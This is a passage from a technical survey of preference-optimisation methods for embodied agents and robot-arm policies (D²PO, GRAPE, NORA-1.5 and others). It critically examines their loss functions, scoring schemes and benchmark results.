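$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{state}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s'_w\mid s,a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s'_w\mid s,a)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s'_l\mid s,a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s'_l\mid s,a)}\right)$$

Training averages both losses over their pairs and minimises

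$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{state}}$$

with $\lambda = 1$, so the two count equally.

Some state pairs may be too easy for a model to learn much about the house from them. In one sample from Wang and colleagues, the action is "open microwave", the chosen description mentions an open microwave, and the rejected one mentions a fridge. A model could get this pair right by matching the object's name, without understanding what opening a door does.

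### Results on VoTa-Bench

Wang and colleagues built their test, VoTa-Bench, by adding images to LoTa-Bench, a text-only planning benchmark based on ALFRED. VoTa-Bench has 549 tasks in rooms with the same layouts as the training rooms and 646 in rooms with new layouts. The six types of task are examining an object under a lamp, moving an object, stacking objects and moving them, and cleaning, heating or cooling an object before putting it somewhere. The average solution length ranges from about 4 actions for the lamp tasks to 18 for heating. The planner has eight kinds of action, including finding, picking up, opening and slicing, and must finish within 25 steps.

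Qwen2-VL 7B, LLaVA-1.6 7B and LLaMA-3.2 11B all went through the same training: supervised fine-tuning on 4,500 steps from successful paths, then one pass of preference training, for which 15,000 samples were collected. The path score gives a successful attempt full credit if it is no longer than the expert's solution, and half credit if it is twice as long. All results are percentages.

| Model and training | Success, seen rooms | Path score, seen rooms | Success, unseen rooms | Path score, unseen rooms |
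|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B, SFT | 44.6 | 40.3 | 50.8 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B, action-only DPO | 53.9 | 49.4 | 57.6 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B, D²PO | 58.1 | 53.3 | 61.5 | 57.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B, SFT | 41.4 | 37.6 | 48.1 | 44.3 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B, action-only DPO | 49.5 | 44.4 | 58.8 | 51.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B, D²PO | 54.8 | 50.2 | 61.6 | 55.8 |
| LLaMA-3.2 11B, SFT | 43.0 | 35.3 | 50.3 | 46.0 |
| LLaMA-3.2 11B, action-only DPO | 46.1 | 39.7 | 52.3 | 47.4 |
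| LLaMA-3.2 11B, D²PO | 51.2 | 44.8 | 57.6 | 52.3 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 14.4 | 10.4 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, five examples | 23.5 | 18.8 | – | – |

Action pairs improved success for all three models, and state pairs added another 3 to 5 points. In the seen rooms, state pairs led each model to complete 23 to 29 more tasks. The gain is consistent across models and rooms, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Why the state pairs help remains unclear, because they also add training data that GPT-4o wrote. SFT on the same descriptions would show whether the preference format matters, but Wang and colleagues did not test it.

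Most of the improvement in path score comes from completing more tasks. Dividing the path score by the success rate gives the average credit per successful attempt. For Qwen2-VL in seen rooms, this average rose only from 0.90 after SFT to 0.92 after D²PO. For LLaMA-3.2 it rose from 0.82 to 0.88, so its plans became noticeably shorter.

GPT-4o's low scores show that a model can be a useful judge of a task it does badly. It rates each step after seeing the result, and the simulator separately checks the final state. But GPT-4o had no training on this environment, and SFT alone put Qwen2-VL 30 points ahead of it, so the comparison is weak evidence about preference training.

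Every trained model scored higher in the unseen rooms than in the seen ones, but the two sets contain different mixes of tasks. The unseen set has a larger share of the short lamp tasks, for instance. It is therefore more useful to compare training methods within the same set of rooms, and D²PO kept its lead in that comparison. Stacking remained difficult in both sets. After D²PO, Qwen2-VL completed 12.5% of stacking tasks in seen rooms and 11.4% in unseen ones.

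An error count for Qwen2-VL in seen rooms partly supports the argument about consequences. Wang and colleagues had another language model, DeepSeek-R1, classify the mistakes. Errors of order, such as putting down an object before picking it up, fell from 212 after SFT to 157 with action-only DPO and 141 with D²PO. These are the errors that a world model should prevent, yet 55 of the total reduction of 71 came with the action pairs alone. Errors in handling objects fell from 144 to 141 and then to 128, so 13 of the total reduction of 16 came with the state pairs.

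They also varied the method in three ways:

- Data: D²PO outperformed SFT at every size from 2,000 SFT and 6,000 preference samples to 15,000 and 50,000. Its success levelled off or fell slightly at the larger sizes. They suspect overfitting, because both kinds of data come from the same searches.
- Model size: the relative gain over SFT was between 23% and 33% for models from 2 to 72 billion parameters.
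- Prediction: a version that predicted the next state from the goal and history, without being told the action, did worse in seen rooms but better in unseen ones.

### One search, and what it costs

Wang and colleagues ran the search with the original Qwen2-VL-7B and did not repeat it with a trained planner, so they tested only a single round of D²PO. The rejected actions are mistakes that Qwen2-VL made before SFT, some of which SFT may already have corrected. LLaVA and LLaMA trained on Qwen2-VL's attempts instead of their own. LLaVA still gained 8 points from the action pairs in seen rooms, which suggests that it makes mistakes similar to Qwen2-VL's.

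*MCTS-EP* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does alternate between search and preference training. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which *SEEA-R1* (2025), another method for embodied agents, describes in four steps. The search follows the most promising branches to the edge of the tree, adds new candidate actions there, plays the task out from there several times, and uses the results to update the value of every action along the path. These complete attempts provide much the same information as Xiong and colleagues' continuations. Xu and colleagues report 92% success on the text version of ALFWorld and 87% on a visual version, with the average number of steps falling from 18.7 to 10.2 and from 19.5 to 9.9. Because the models and training differ, scores above ETO's can't be credited to the repeated search alone.

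Wang and colleagues do not report how many simulator steps their search used, but the number can be estimated from its settings. Each explored state requires five executed actions and five ratings from GPT-4o. A 12-step task, which is about average for the benchmark, takes 60 executions if one action survives at each state, but about 20,000 if two survive, because the number of states then doubles at every level. The number of executions therefore depends heavily on how strictly GPT-4o rates the actions.

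The simulator must also return to the same state before each candidate action, which isn't possible in a real kitchen because some actions, such as slicing, can't be undone. A robot could instead start again with fresh objects and repeat all its earlier steps before trying each candidate. Even if the search kept only one of the eight actions per state, a 12-step task would take 390 actions and 60 resets. At 20 seconds per action, that is more than two hours, not counting the resets. Each replay would also have to end in nearly the same state.

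Wang and colleagues describe their learning algorithm as independent of simulator metadata and potentially usable in the real world. That is true of the trained planner, which needs only images and a report on whether each action worked, but their data collection uses the simulator to check goals and help describe states. The practical route is to search in simulation and then transfer the planner to a robot, though they acknowledge that the simulator may not capture real conditions.

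### TriPhysBench: preferences over complete solutions

*TriPhysBench* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies preference training to a task where restoring a state is easy. Its agents answer physics questions about recorded videos, such as how fast a falling bicycle wheel would spin if all its energy went into rotation. They can search the web and run Python code but can't affect the scene in the video, so they are embodied only in the sense that their questions concern physical events.

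After SFT on verified solutions, the model attempts each of 300 training questions again. For each question, Sun and colleagues keep up to two partial attempts in which the model has found the right reference value, such as the diameter of a wheel, and have it complete each one four times. Going back to a partial attempt only requires reloading its text. A completed trajectory can be the chosen one in a preference pair if its answer scores at least 0.9 out of 1, it uses the reference value, and a language model rates its reasoning at 0.75 or higher. A trajectory with no answer, or a score below 0.5, can be the rejected one. They discard those in between so that a nearly correct solution doesn't count as a failure.

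If no attempt qualifies as the chosen response, they use a verified solution from the SFT stage. Some of these solutions came from Gemini-3.6-Flash, a stronger model, so the agent doesn't generate all of its own training data.

Complete solutions vary greatly in length, and a log-ratio summed over tokens tends to grow with length. Sun and colleagues therefore divide it by the number of tokens $n(\tau)$ that the model generated in trajectory $\tau$:

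$$\rho_\theta(x,\tau) = \frac{\log\pi_\theta(\tau\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau\mid x)}{n(\tau)}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,w\,\log\sigma\!\Big(\beta\bar n\,\big[\rho_\theta(x,\tau^+)-\rho_\theta(x,\tau^-)\big]\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the video and question, $\tau^+$ and $\tau^-$ are the chosen and rejected trajectories, and $w$ balances the two kinds of question in the benchmark. The average length $\bar n$ restores the usual scale. Suppose the chosen trajectory has 1,000 tokens and the rejected one 4,000, and training raises the log-probability of each chosen token by 0.001 and lowers that of each rejected token by the same amount. In ordinary DPO the log-ratios are +1 and −4, so the rejected trajectory accounts for four-fifths of the margin. After normalisation, both contribute equally.

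On 110 test questions, preference training raised the average answer score from 51.0 to 54.2 for a 4-billion-parameter model, from 53.4 to 54.6 for a 9-billion-parameter model, and from 49.4 to 58.2 for a 27-billion-parameter model. Sun and colleagues estimated the standard error of a score on this test at about 4.8 points and trained each model only once. The two smaller gains could easily be noise, and repeated training runs are needed to confirm even the largest.

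## GRAPE: repeated preference training of a robot arm with machine-written scores

GRAPE (Generalizing Robot Policy via Preference Alignment) trains a policy that controls a robot arm directly, whereas ETO and D²PO train planners that choose actions and leave the movement to a simulator. Zhang and colleagues released GRAPE in November 2024 and built it on OpenVLA, an open VLA with 7 billion parameters that outputs one action at a time. Frontier systems have since largely moved to flow matching, so GRAPE's success rates are mainly of historical interest, but its comparisons between ways of choosing preference pairs are still useful.

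In each round, the current policy attempts every task five times. A program scores the attempts, and the best and worst attempts at each task form a preference pair. One pass of training over these pairs produces the policy for the next round.

### A preference loss for whole attempts

Zhang and colleagues call their loss trajectory-wise preference optimization (TPO). It is the DPO loss with a complete trajectory as the behaviour, so it involves the probability of an entire attempt, which depends on the world as well as the policy. Let $\zeta$ be a trajectory with observations $o_1,\dots,o_T$ and actions $a_1,\dots,a_T$, and let $q$ be the instruction. Starting from $o_1$, the probability of $\zeta$ under a policy $\pi$ is

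$$p_\pi(\zeta\mid o_1,q)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid o_t,q)\;\prod_{t=1}^{T-1}P(o_{t+1}\mid o_1,a_1,\dots,o_t,a_t)$$

The first product contains the policy's action probabilities. The second contains the probability of each new camera image, which nobody knows because it depends on friction, lighting and the weight of the objects. This second product is the same for the trained policy and the reference policy, so it cancels in their ratio and leaves only the sum of the log-ratios of the individual actions. Call this sum $d_\theta(\zeta)$. OpenVLA outputs actions as binned tokens, with 256 bins for each number, as Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, so every term comes directly from the network's output. For a chosen trajectory $\zeta_w$ and a rejected one $\zeta_l$, the loss is

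$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[d_\theta(\zeta_w)-d_\theta(\zeta_l)\big]\Big)$$

As in ordinary DPO, the normalising term $Z$ cancels only if both attempts share a starting state and an instruction. Liu and colleagues describe such matched attempts as difficult to obtain. (Zhang and colleagues write $Z$ as a function of the trajectory, but if it differed between the two trajectories it would not cancel.)

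GRAPE's loss doesn't adjust for length, unlike the one Sun and colleagues use for TriPhysBench. If the arm succeeds in 100 steps and fails in an attempt that runs to a 200-step limit, the rejected attempt contributes twice as many terms.

### How GRAPE scores an attempt

A success check alone would sort the five attempts into two groups without ranking them further. Zhang and colleagues therefore combine it with two graded scores. One measures how well the attempt went at each stage of the task, and several pretrained models help to produce it:

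1. Hamster, a vision-language model, receives the instruction and an image of the scene and divides the task into stages. Putting a grape in a bowl has three: grasp the grape, move it to the bowl and drop it.
2. Image models locate keypoints, such as the centres of the grape and the bowl.
3. GPT-4o writes short Python functions for each stage. Each takes the position of the gripper and the keypoints and returns a cost. For the grasping stage, the cost can be the distance from the gripper to the centre of the grape.

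The cost of stage $i$ is a weighted sum, and the external score of an attempt combines all $S$ stages:

$$C_i=\sum_j w_j\max(0,\;c_{ij}-\tau_{ij}),\qquad R_{\mathrm{ext}}=\prod_{i=1}^{S}e^{-C_i}$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is the cost that the $j$-th function returns, $w_j$ is that function's weight, and $\tau_{ij}$ is a tolerance below which the cost does not count. An attempt with no cost scores 1. One with stage costs of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 scores $e^{-0.8}$, or about 0.45.

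Zhang and colleagues chose this form because a bad early stage usually spoils the later ones. However, a product of exponentials is the exponential of the total, so the order of the stages doesn't affect the score. If the 0.5 were in the first stage instead of the second, the attempt would still score 0.45. An early mistake counts for more only if it also raises the later costs.

The written functions can also miss a failure. In Zhang and colleagues' printed example for the grape task, the second function's description refers to the distance between the grape and the bowl, but its code computes the distance between the gripper and the bowl. The third function has the same flaw. A gripper that loses the grape on the way and arrives empty therefore scores no worse in these two stages than one that delivers it.

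The total score adds the policy's own log-likelihood of the attempt and a flag $I$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

$$R(\zeta)=0.01\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi(a_t\mid o_t,q)+0.01\,R_{\mathrm{ext}}(\zeta)+2\,I(\zeta)$$

The table applies this formula to five invented attempts at one task.

| Attempt | Stage costs | External score | Log-likelihood | Success | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.45 | −60 | yes | 1.40 |
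| B | 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.67 | −90 | yes | 1.11 |
| C | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.74 | −140 | yes | 0.61 |
| D | 0.3, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.14 | −70 | no | −0.70 |
| E | 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 | 0.05 | −120 | no | −1.20 |

The general method pairs each of the $m$ best attempts with each of the $m$ worst, which gives $m^2$ pairs. With $m=2$, the four pairs are A over D, A over E, B over D and B over E. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues used only one pair per task, which here would be A over E.

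### Scoring by the policy's own likelihood

Attempt C has the lowest costs of the three successes but ranks third because the policy rarely acts that way. Attempt A ranks first despite having the highest costs. The three parts of the printed formula do not contribute comparably, although Zhang and colleagues write that their weights make them do so. The external score can add at most 0.01, and a difference of 1 in log-likelihood is enough to cancel that. For a 130-step attempt by an arm with seven action dimensions, the log-likelihood is a sum over 910 tokens, so differences much larger than 1 are likely.

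The likelihood can even outweigh success. Suppose the average log-probability per token is −0.3. A failure that ends after 100 steps has a log-likelihood of −210, and a success that takes 200 steps has −420. Without the tiny external term, the failure scores −2.1 and the success −2.2, so the failure ranks higher.

Zhang and colleagues include the term because they think both an external judge and the model itself should confirm that a trajectory is good. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) later found some support for this in *Trust Your Instincts*. In 2,000 simulated rollouts by OpenVLA-OFT, a successor to OpenVLA, attempts with a higher average log-probability succeeded more often. The researchers used the average because a sum penalises long attempts and may favour short, useless ones.

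They also found that confidence alone was inadequate as a reward for stable training. Instead, they select the most confident attempt at each task and reward other attempts for moving similarly. They keep the five most confident selected attempts from all rounds so far, because the best attempt in a single batch may still be poor.

The likelihood term can favour what the policy already does, even if it correlates with success. Suppose the arm usually grasps a mug by the rim, which works, and occasionally by the handle, which works better. The term gives the rim grasp a higher score because it is more probable under the policy. Training then makes that grasp more probable, so it scores higher still in the next round, and the handle grasp may stop appearing among the five attempts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking needs sufficiently diverse attempts, and this term tends to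 reduce that diversity.

### Results on a real arm

For the physical experiments, Zhang and colleagues used a Franka arm with a Robotiq gripper. They first trained OpenVLA on 320 demonstrations: 220 of picking up and placing objects, 50 of pressing buttons and 50 of knocking things over. They then had the resulting policy attempt 15 tasks five times each, and kept 30 of the 75 trajectories, or 15 pairs. This is very little data by the standards of language models. At two minutes per attempt, all 75 attempts take two and a half hours.

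The researchers tested each model ten times on each of 30 tasks, with the same starting positions for every model. The comparison includes Octo (another pretrained robot policy) and a step-wise version of DPO, which compares single actions instead of whole attempts. All figures are percentages of attempts that succeeded.

| Test | Tasks | Octo, SFT | OpenVLA, SFT | OpenVLA, step-wise DPO | GRAPE |
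|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain tasks and changed surroundings | 12 | 10.0 | 38.3 | 45.0 | 59.2 |
| Unfamiliar objects | 4 | 5.0 | 25.0 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Other actions | 7 | 4.3 | 24.3 | 30.0 | 35.7 |
| Reworded instructions | 4 | 0.0 | 45.0 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| Left and right | 3 | 0.0 | 20.0 | 33.3 | 46.7 |
| All | 30 | 5.7 | 32.3 | 39.3 | 50.3 |

GRAPE succeeded in 151 of 300 trials, compared with 118 for step-wise DPO and 97 for SFT. If the trials are independent, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 4 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain GRAPE's 11-point lead over step-wise DPO, though it could easily explain some of the smaller differences. On reworded instructions, GRAPE completed only two more trials than SFT and grasped the object less often, in 55% of trials compared with 65%.

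The headline figures in the paper are relative gains, so they are larger than the percentage-point gains. Zhang and colleagues report in their abstract a 51.79% increase in success on in-domain tasks, which is the average of the relative gains on the real arm and in simulation. On the real arm, success on the four in-domain tasks rose from 45% to 67.5%, a gain of 22.5 percentage points, or 50% in relative terms. In simulation it rose from 28% to 43%, a gain of 15 points, or 53.57% in relative terms.

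Some of the "unseen" tasks may also have been used in preference training. The test of other actions and the preference training data each include three button tasks and two knocking tasks, which may be the same ones.

### Several rounds in simulation

Zhang and colleagues ran the loop for three rounds in Simpler-Env, a simulator designed to predict how policies will perform on real robots. They started from a policy trained with SFT on 100 trajectories. The figures are again success rates in per cent.

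| Tasks | SFT | Step-wise DPO | GRAPE, round 1 | GRAPE, round 2 | GRAPE, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-domain | 28.0 | 32.0 | 43.0 | 45.0 | 45.5 |
| Unseen objects | 32.7 | 34.7 | 40.7 | 40.3 | 40.7 |
| New sizes and shapes | 29.5 | 33.8 | 41.8 | 44.3 | 44.5 |
| Reworded instructions | 28.0 | 34.5 | 47.0 | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| Average | 29.5 | 33.7 | 43.1 | 44.8 | 44.9 |

Success on in-domain tasks rose by 15 points in the first round, 2 in the second and 0.5 in the third, for a total of 17.5. Zhang and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to convergence. The policy did not get worse with further rounds, unlike ETO's agent on ALFWorld.

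These results are good evidence for one round of training but weak evidence for repeating it. Every success rate on a single task is a multiple of 2%, which suggests 50 attempts per task. If so, the standard error of a difference between two averages is more than 2 points, and the second and third rounds together added only 1.8 points. The comparison with step-wise DPO also uses the policy from the first round. On the real arm, all the attempts used for preference training came from the SFT policy, so that training also amounts to a single round.

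It is also unclear how new the other simulated tasks were, because the policy may have practised some of those used to test generalisation. The preference data came from 80 attempts, five per task, which implies 16 tasks, but the in-domain set has only four.

The gains were much smaller on LIBERO, another set of simulated manipulation tasks, where GRAPE used only 20 attempts for preference training and outperformed SFT by an average of 2.7 points.

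### Which part of the score matters

Zhang and colleagues also trained policies in Simpler-Env on pairs that they chose in different ways, always with the trajectory-wise loss.

| Choice of pairs | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| Full score | 43.1 |
| Score without the policy's likelihood | 38.6 |
| Score without the stage costs | 36.8 |
| Random success paired with random failure | 34.6 |
| Score without the success flag | 34.4 |

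Training on random pairs of a success and a failure beat SFT by 5.1 points, while training on pairs chosen with the full score beat it by 13.6. More than half of the gain therefore came from selecting particular successes and failures. Random pairs also did about as well as step-wise DPO, so the trajectory-wise loss alone probably doesn't explain GRAPE's lead. Wu and colleagues later found that pairs of actions from the same state work better than pairs of whole trajectories.

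Removing the stage costs lowered success by 6.3 points, which is hard to explain because in the printed formula they can rarely change which attempt ranks first or last. The code may have scaled the scores differently from the formula, or success may vary by several points from one training run to another. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because there is only one result for each version.

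Liu and colleagues provide indirect evidence that a detailed score helps. They applied GRAPE's form of DPO to OpenVLA in a simulated pick-and-place task, but ranked the attempts only by a sparse reward for completing stages. In two training runs per method, DPO learned little and PPO did better. Liu and colleagues suggest that the sparse reward could not separate good attempts from mediocre ones, and that the policy encountered states missing from its fixed dataset. They left out GRAPE's graded scores, so they did not test the full method. PPO's advantage also depended on constant access to a simulator, and its main training run took about 42 hours on one A100 processor.

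Machine-written scores also work with reinforcement learning. In *TGRPO*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a reward for each stage of a simulated task, then trained OpenVLA with a variant of GRPO. They object that GRAPE gathers a large batch of attempts before it trains, so the policy moves away from the one that produced the data. Their method collects new attempts after every update and, they report, trains two to three times as efficiently. It has a higher overall success rate than SFT and PPO on ten object-placing tasks, but this comparison leaves out GRAPE. The method also requires several identical copies of the scene to run in parallel, which is easy in a simulator and expensive with real arms.

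### Changing the objective through the labeller

Because the preferences come from written cost functions, a developer can change what the policy learns without changing the loss. Zhang and colleagues trained a safety version with a lower tolerance for collision costs and an efficiency version with a lower tolerance for path costs. For the safety version, they used the score to select safe attempts, then applied preference training to the SFT policy.

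The table shows the average length of an attempt on the real arm.

| Model | Cost that the scoring emphasised | Steps per attempt | Change from SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, SFT | – | 142.3 | – |
| GRAPE | Task completion | 131.7 | −7.5% |
| GRAPE-Safety | Collisions | 146.1 | +2.7% |
| GRAPE-Efficiency | Path length | 125.8 | −11.6% |

The safety version takes slightly longer than the SFT policy, as one would expect if it goes around obstacles. The standard version became faster without any emphasis on speed, possibly because its likelihood term favours short attempts.

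Zhang and colleagues report a 44% reduction in the collision rate, again a relative figure. They describe the success rates of the safety and efficiency versions as comparable with the SFT policy's. This is a lenient standard, because the policy trained for task completion is much better than SFT. Comparing these versions with standard GRAPE would be a fairer test of how training for safety affects task success.

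In one test, Zhang and colleagues told the arm to put a white box in a black pot and placed an obstacle between them. The SFT policy failed. The policy trained for task completion delivered the box but hit the obstacle, while the one trained for safety delivered it without a collision. The printed cost functions for task completion contain no term for obstacles, so an attempt that knocks something over can still be the chosen one if the box ends up in the pot.

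The printed safety functions add such a term, which applies when the gripper comes within 0.1 units of an obstacle. If the units are metres, passing 4 centimetres away adds a penalty of 0.06 and lowers the external score from 1 to 0.94. The term measures only the gripper's distance from the obstacle, so the arm's elbow or the box it carries could hit the obstacle without any penalty.

When two attempts succeed but only one hits something, these weights let the external score separate them by at most 0.01, so the likelihood term usually determines which ranks higher. Training for safety therefore requires a larger weight on the external score or a separate step that removes unsafe attempts. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that someone must tune the tolerances by hand for each objective, which takes expertise and can introduce subjective bias.

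## NORA-1.5: ranking a robot's proposed actions without carrying them out

NORA-1.5 ranks proposed actions without moving the robot, whereas GRAPE needed a real arm to carry out 75 attempts before a program could score them. The NORA-1.5 policy proposes several action chunks for a moment in a recorded demonstration, an evaluator ranks them, and DPO trains the policy on the ranking. In *NORA-1.5*, Hung, Majumder and colleagues (2025) tested the method in two simulators and on a real arm.

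The policy can output actions in two forms. Its backbone, NORA, is a 3-billion-parameter VLA that outputs actions as compressed FAST tokens. Hung and colleagues added a flow-matching network of about 400 million parameters, which produces a chunk of five actions from the backbone's internal representation of the image and instruction. They trained the two parts together on Open X-Embodiment, a large public collection of robot demonstrations, then used SFT to adapt them to each simulator or robot before applying DPO.

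### Two scores for each proposal

One score depends on where a chunk would lead. To predict this, Hung and colleagues use V-JEPA2-AC, a world model with 1.3 billion parameters. It receives the current image and a chunk of actions, and predicts the embedding of the image that the camera would record afterwards. An embedding is a list of numbers that summarises an image, so the model doesn't have to generate every pixel. The closer the predicted embedding is to that of a goal image, the higher the score. The other score depends only on how close the chunk is to the one the demonstrator performed at that moment:

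$$R_{\text{goal}}(a)=-\big\|E(o_{\text{goal}})-W(o_t,a)\big\|_1,\qquad R_{\text{action}}(a)=-\big\|a^*-a\big\|_1$$

$$R(a)=R_{\text{goal}}(a)+0.5\,R_{\text{action}}(a)$$

Here $o_t$ is the current image, $E$ the image encoder, $W$ the world model and $a^*$ the demonstrator's chunk. Both distances are sums of absolute differences. Hung and colleagues state the half weight in their text, but their printed equation uses the goal score for both terms. This must be a misprint, because the sum would then be 1.5 times the goal score, which ranks proposals exactly as the goal score alone does.

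Suppose the gripper is above the mug and the demonstrator is about to lower it to the handle. The goal image is the last frame of the demonstration, which shows the mug on the tray and the gripper beside it. The table gives invented distances for three proposals.

| Proposal | Distance from goal | Distance from demonstrator's chunk | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: lower the gripper to the handle | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.90 |
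| B: move to the tray without the mug | 0.60 | 0.80 | −1.00 |
| C: stay almost still | 0.90 | 0.70 | −1.25 |

B ranks first on the goal score alone, because it brings the gripper to its position in the final image. Adding the distance from the demonstrator puts A first, so A becomes the chosen chunk in a pair with B. B would rank first only if its distance from the goal were below 0.50.

This correction works only if no other way is as good as the demonstrator's. If B had been an equally good grasp from the other side of the mug, with the same two distances, the combined score would still have ranked it below A. Hung and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of the action score and rely on the goal score to offset it.

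The half weight is also a poor guide to how much each score matters, because the two distances have different units and the formula does not put them on a common scale. If the proposals typically differed by 0.01 in distance from the goal and by 0.5 in distance from the demonstrator's action, the action score would determine the ranking in nearly every pair.

*RoboMonkey* (2025), which Hung and colleagues cite for the action score, uses the same kind of label to train a verifier that chooses among the policy's proposals while the robot runs. To make the training data, it samples many actions for a recorded observation, groups similar ones, and compares every pair of group representatives by their distance from the demonstrated action. The policy stays the same, so the robot has to generate and check several proposals every time it acts, whereas Hung and colleagues do this work once, during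 training.

### End goals and subgoals

Hung and colleagues tried two kinds of goal image. The end goal is the final frame of the demonstration, and the subgoal is the frame five actions ahead, when the chunk would finish.

An end goal lets the policy take a different route from the demonstrator's. But five actions rarely change a scene much, so the proposals may all be almost equally far from the final image, and small errors in the world model's predictions can then decide the ranking. The move that makes the scene look most like the goal may also be a bad one, as with proposal B. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), which introduced the world model, gives this second problem as the reason that tasks such as picking and placing without intermediate images require planning many steps ahead.

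A subgoal avoids both problems, but it still depends on the demonstrator, because the frame five actions ahead shows what the demonstrator's own chunk achieved. The subgoal score therefore compares the policy's outcome with the demonstrator's, while the action score compares their movements. A chunk that takes a slightly different path to the same position gets a good subgoal score, but one that begins a completely different route to the mug does not.

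### The loss for the flow-matching network

Any two proposals with different scores can form a preference pair. For the flow-matching network, Hung and colleagues use the same kind of loss as Wu and colleagues, with prediction errors in place of action probabilities. But each comparison uses a single noise level for both chunks, whereas the formula from Wu and colleagues first averages each chunk's error over many noise levels. Because $-\log\sigma$ is convex, averaging the loss over noise levels gives an upper bound on the loss for the averaged errors. Hung and colleagues train the version that outputs FAST tokens with the ordinary DPO loss.

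### Results with each score

The table shows the percentage of successful attempts. Simpler-Env, the simulator Zhang and colleagues used to test GRAPE over several rounds, has two kinds of test. Visual matching places real photographs behind the simulated scene, and variant aggregation changes the lighting, textures, background and surrounding objects. The Galaxea A1 is a real arm that does not appear in the pretraining data. A dash means Hung and colleagues report no result.

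| Label used for DPO | Simpler-Env, visual matching | Simpler-Env, variant aggregation | LIBERO | Galaxea A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 77.9 | 70.7 | 94.5 | 56.9 |
| End goal | 76.4 | 72.5 | 95.0 | – |
| Subgoal | 78.7 | 72.2 | – | – |
| Demonstrator's action | 81.2 | 72.5 | 94.9 | 57.7 |
| End goal and action | 82.8 | 71.9 | 94.8 | 61.5 |
| Subgoal and action | 79.0 | 73.0 | – | 70.0 |

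DPO usually helps, but no label is best in every test. Combining the end goal with the action score adds 4.9 points in visual matching, more than any other label, but 1.2 points in variant aggregation, less than any other. The average gain over the five labels is 1.7 points in each of the two tests. Hung and colleagues' main results table for Simpler-Env uses the combined label, which did best in visual matching, and their main table for LIBERO uses the end goal alone. Someone choosing a label before seeing any test results should expect a smaller gain than the ones in these tables.

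On LIBERO, the SFT version already succeeds in 94.5% of attempts, which leaves little room for improvement. Each version made 6,000 attempts, so the standard error of a difference between two versions is about 0.4 points if the attempts are independent. The gains of 0.3 to 0.5 points could be due to chance.

Ranking actions by the end goal alone lowered the policy's success at one Simpler-Env task, moving an object near another, from 78.7% to 73.9% in visual matching. Hung and colleagues point out that this task also requires the robot to avoid obstacles, which a picture of the finished scene does not convey. Adding the action score raised success to 88.0%, probably because the demonstrators had gone around the obstacles.

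For the Galaxea arm, Hung and colleagues collected 1,000 demonstrations of nine pick-and-place tasks by remote control. These contain about 50,000 frames, compared with 4 million for Simpler-Env, and with so little data the flow-matching network did worse than the version that outputs FAST tokens. The DPO results on the real arm therefore come from the token version. They support the labels, but the flow-matching loss wasn't tested on hardware.

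Each version attempted each of 13 tasks ten times. The subgoal and action scores together raised the number of successes from 74 to 91 out of 130, a difference of about 2.2 standard errors. This is fairly good evidence of an improvement, though the combined score was the best of three labels. Of the 17 extra successes, 16 were on the ten tasks with unfamiliar objects or instructions. The arm also grasped the correct object in 84% of trials, up from 72%, and needed an average of 7.0 chunks to reach a grasp, down from 9.7.

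The action score alone added one success overall, but successes fell from 31 to 28 out of 70 in the seven tasks where the arm put an unfamiliar object on a plate beside distracting objects. Hung and colleagues conclude that several different motions can complete a real task, so imitating a single recorded one adds noise. This explanation accounts for the action score's poor results, but it only partly explains why the subgoal helped, since the subgoal also comes from the demonstrator's route. They did not test either goal score alone on the arm, so it is unclear whether the action score contributed to the best result.

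### The policy's actions in the demonstrator's states

NORA-1.5 learns from its own proposed actions, but only in situations that the demonstrator reached. This helps DPO because both chunks in a pair start from the same recorded observation, so the normalising term cancels and nobody has to reset the scene. Both chunks also come from the same policy, unlike ETO's pairs, which are weaker because their two sides come from different sources.

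As with Agentic-DPO, the disadvantage is that the policy never practises recovering from its own mistakes. If the arm tends to drift right on its way to the mug, DPO can make the drifting chunk less probable at each recorded frame, but no pair shows how to get back once the gripper is off course. Any improvement must come from drifting less often or from generalisation. The lower number of chunks per grasp fits that explanation, since a robot that moves more directly has less to correct.

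The action and subgoal scores do not apply directly to states the robot reaches on its own, because no demonstrator acted in those states. Hung and colleagues warn that the action score gives no guidance once the policy leaves the demonstrated route. The end-goal score could apply more widely, since it needs only a current image and a picture of the finished task. But it depends most on accurate predictions, and it was the only score that lowered average success in visual matching.

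Hung and colleagues describe a single stage of preference training. Repeating it would need no robot time, because the updated policy could propose new chunks for the same frames. The new data would contain the updated policy's mistakes instead of the old policy's, but it would cover the same situations.

### VISTA: pairs from visual tracks

VISTA goes further and takes both actions in each pair from demonstrations. Chen, Jian and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Enhancing Visual Conditioning via Track-Following Preference Optimization in Vision-Language-Action Models* to address a different problem, that a VLA's actions may depend too little on what its camera shows. They measured how much adding noise to the image changed OpenVLA's action probabilities. In 100 simulated rollouts, the change was larger in successful attempts than in failed ones.

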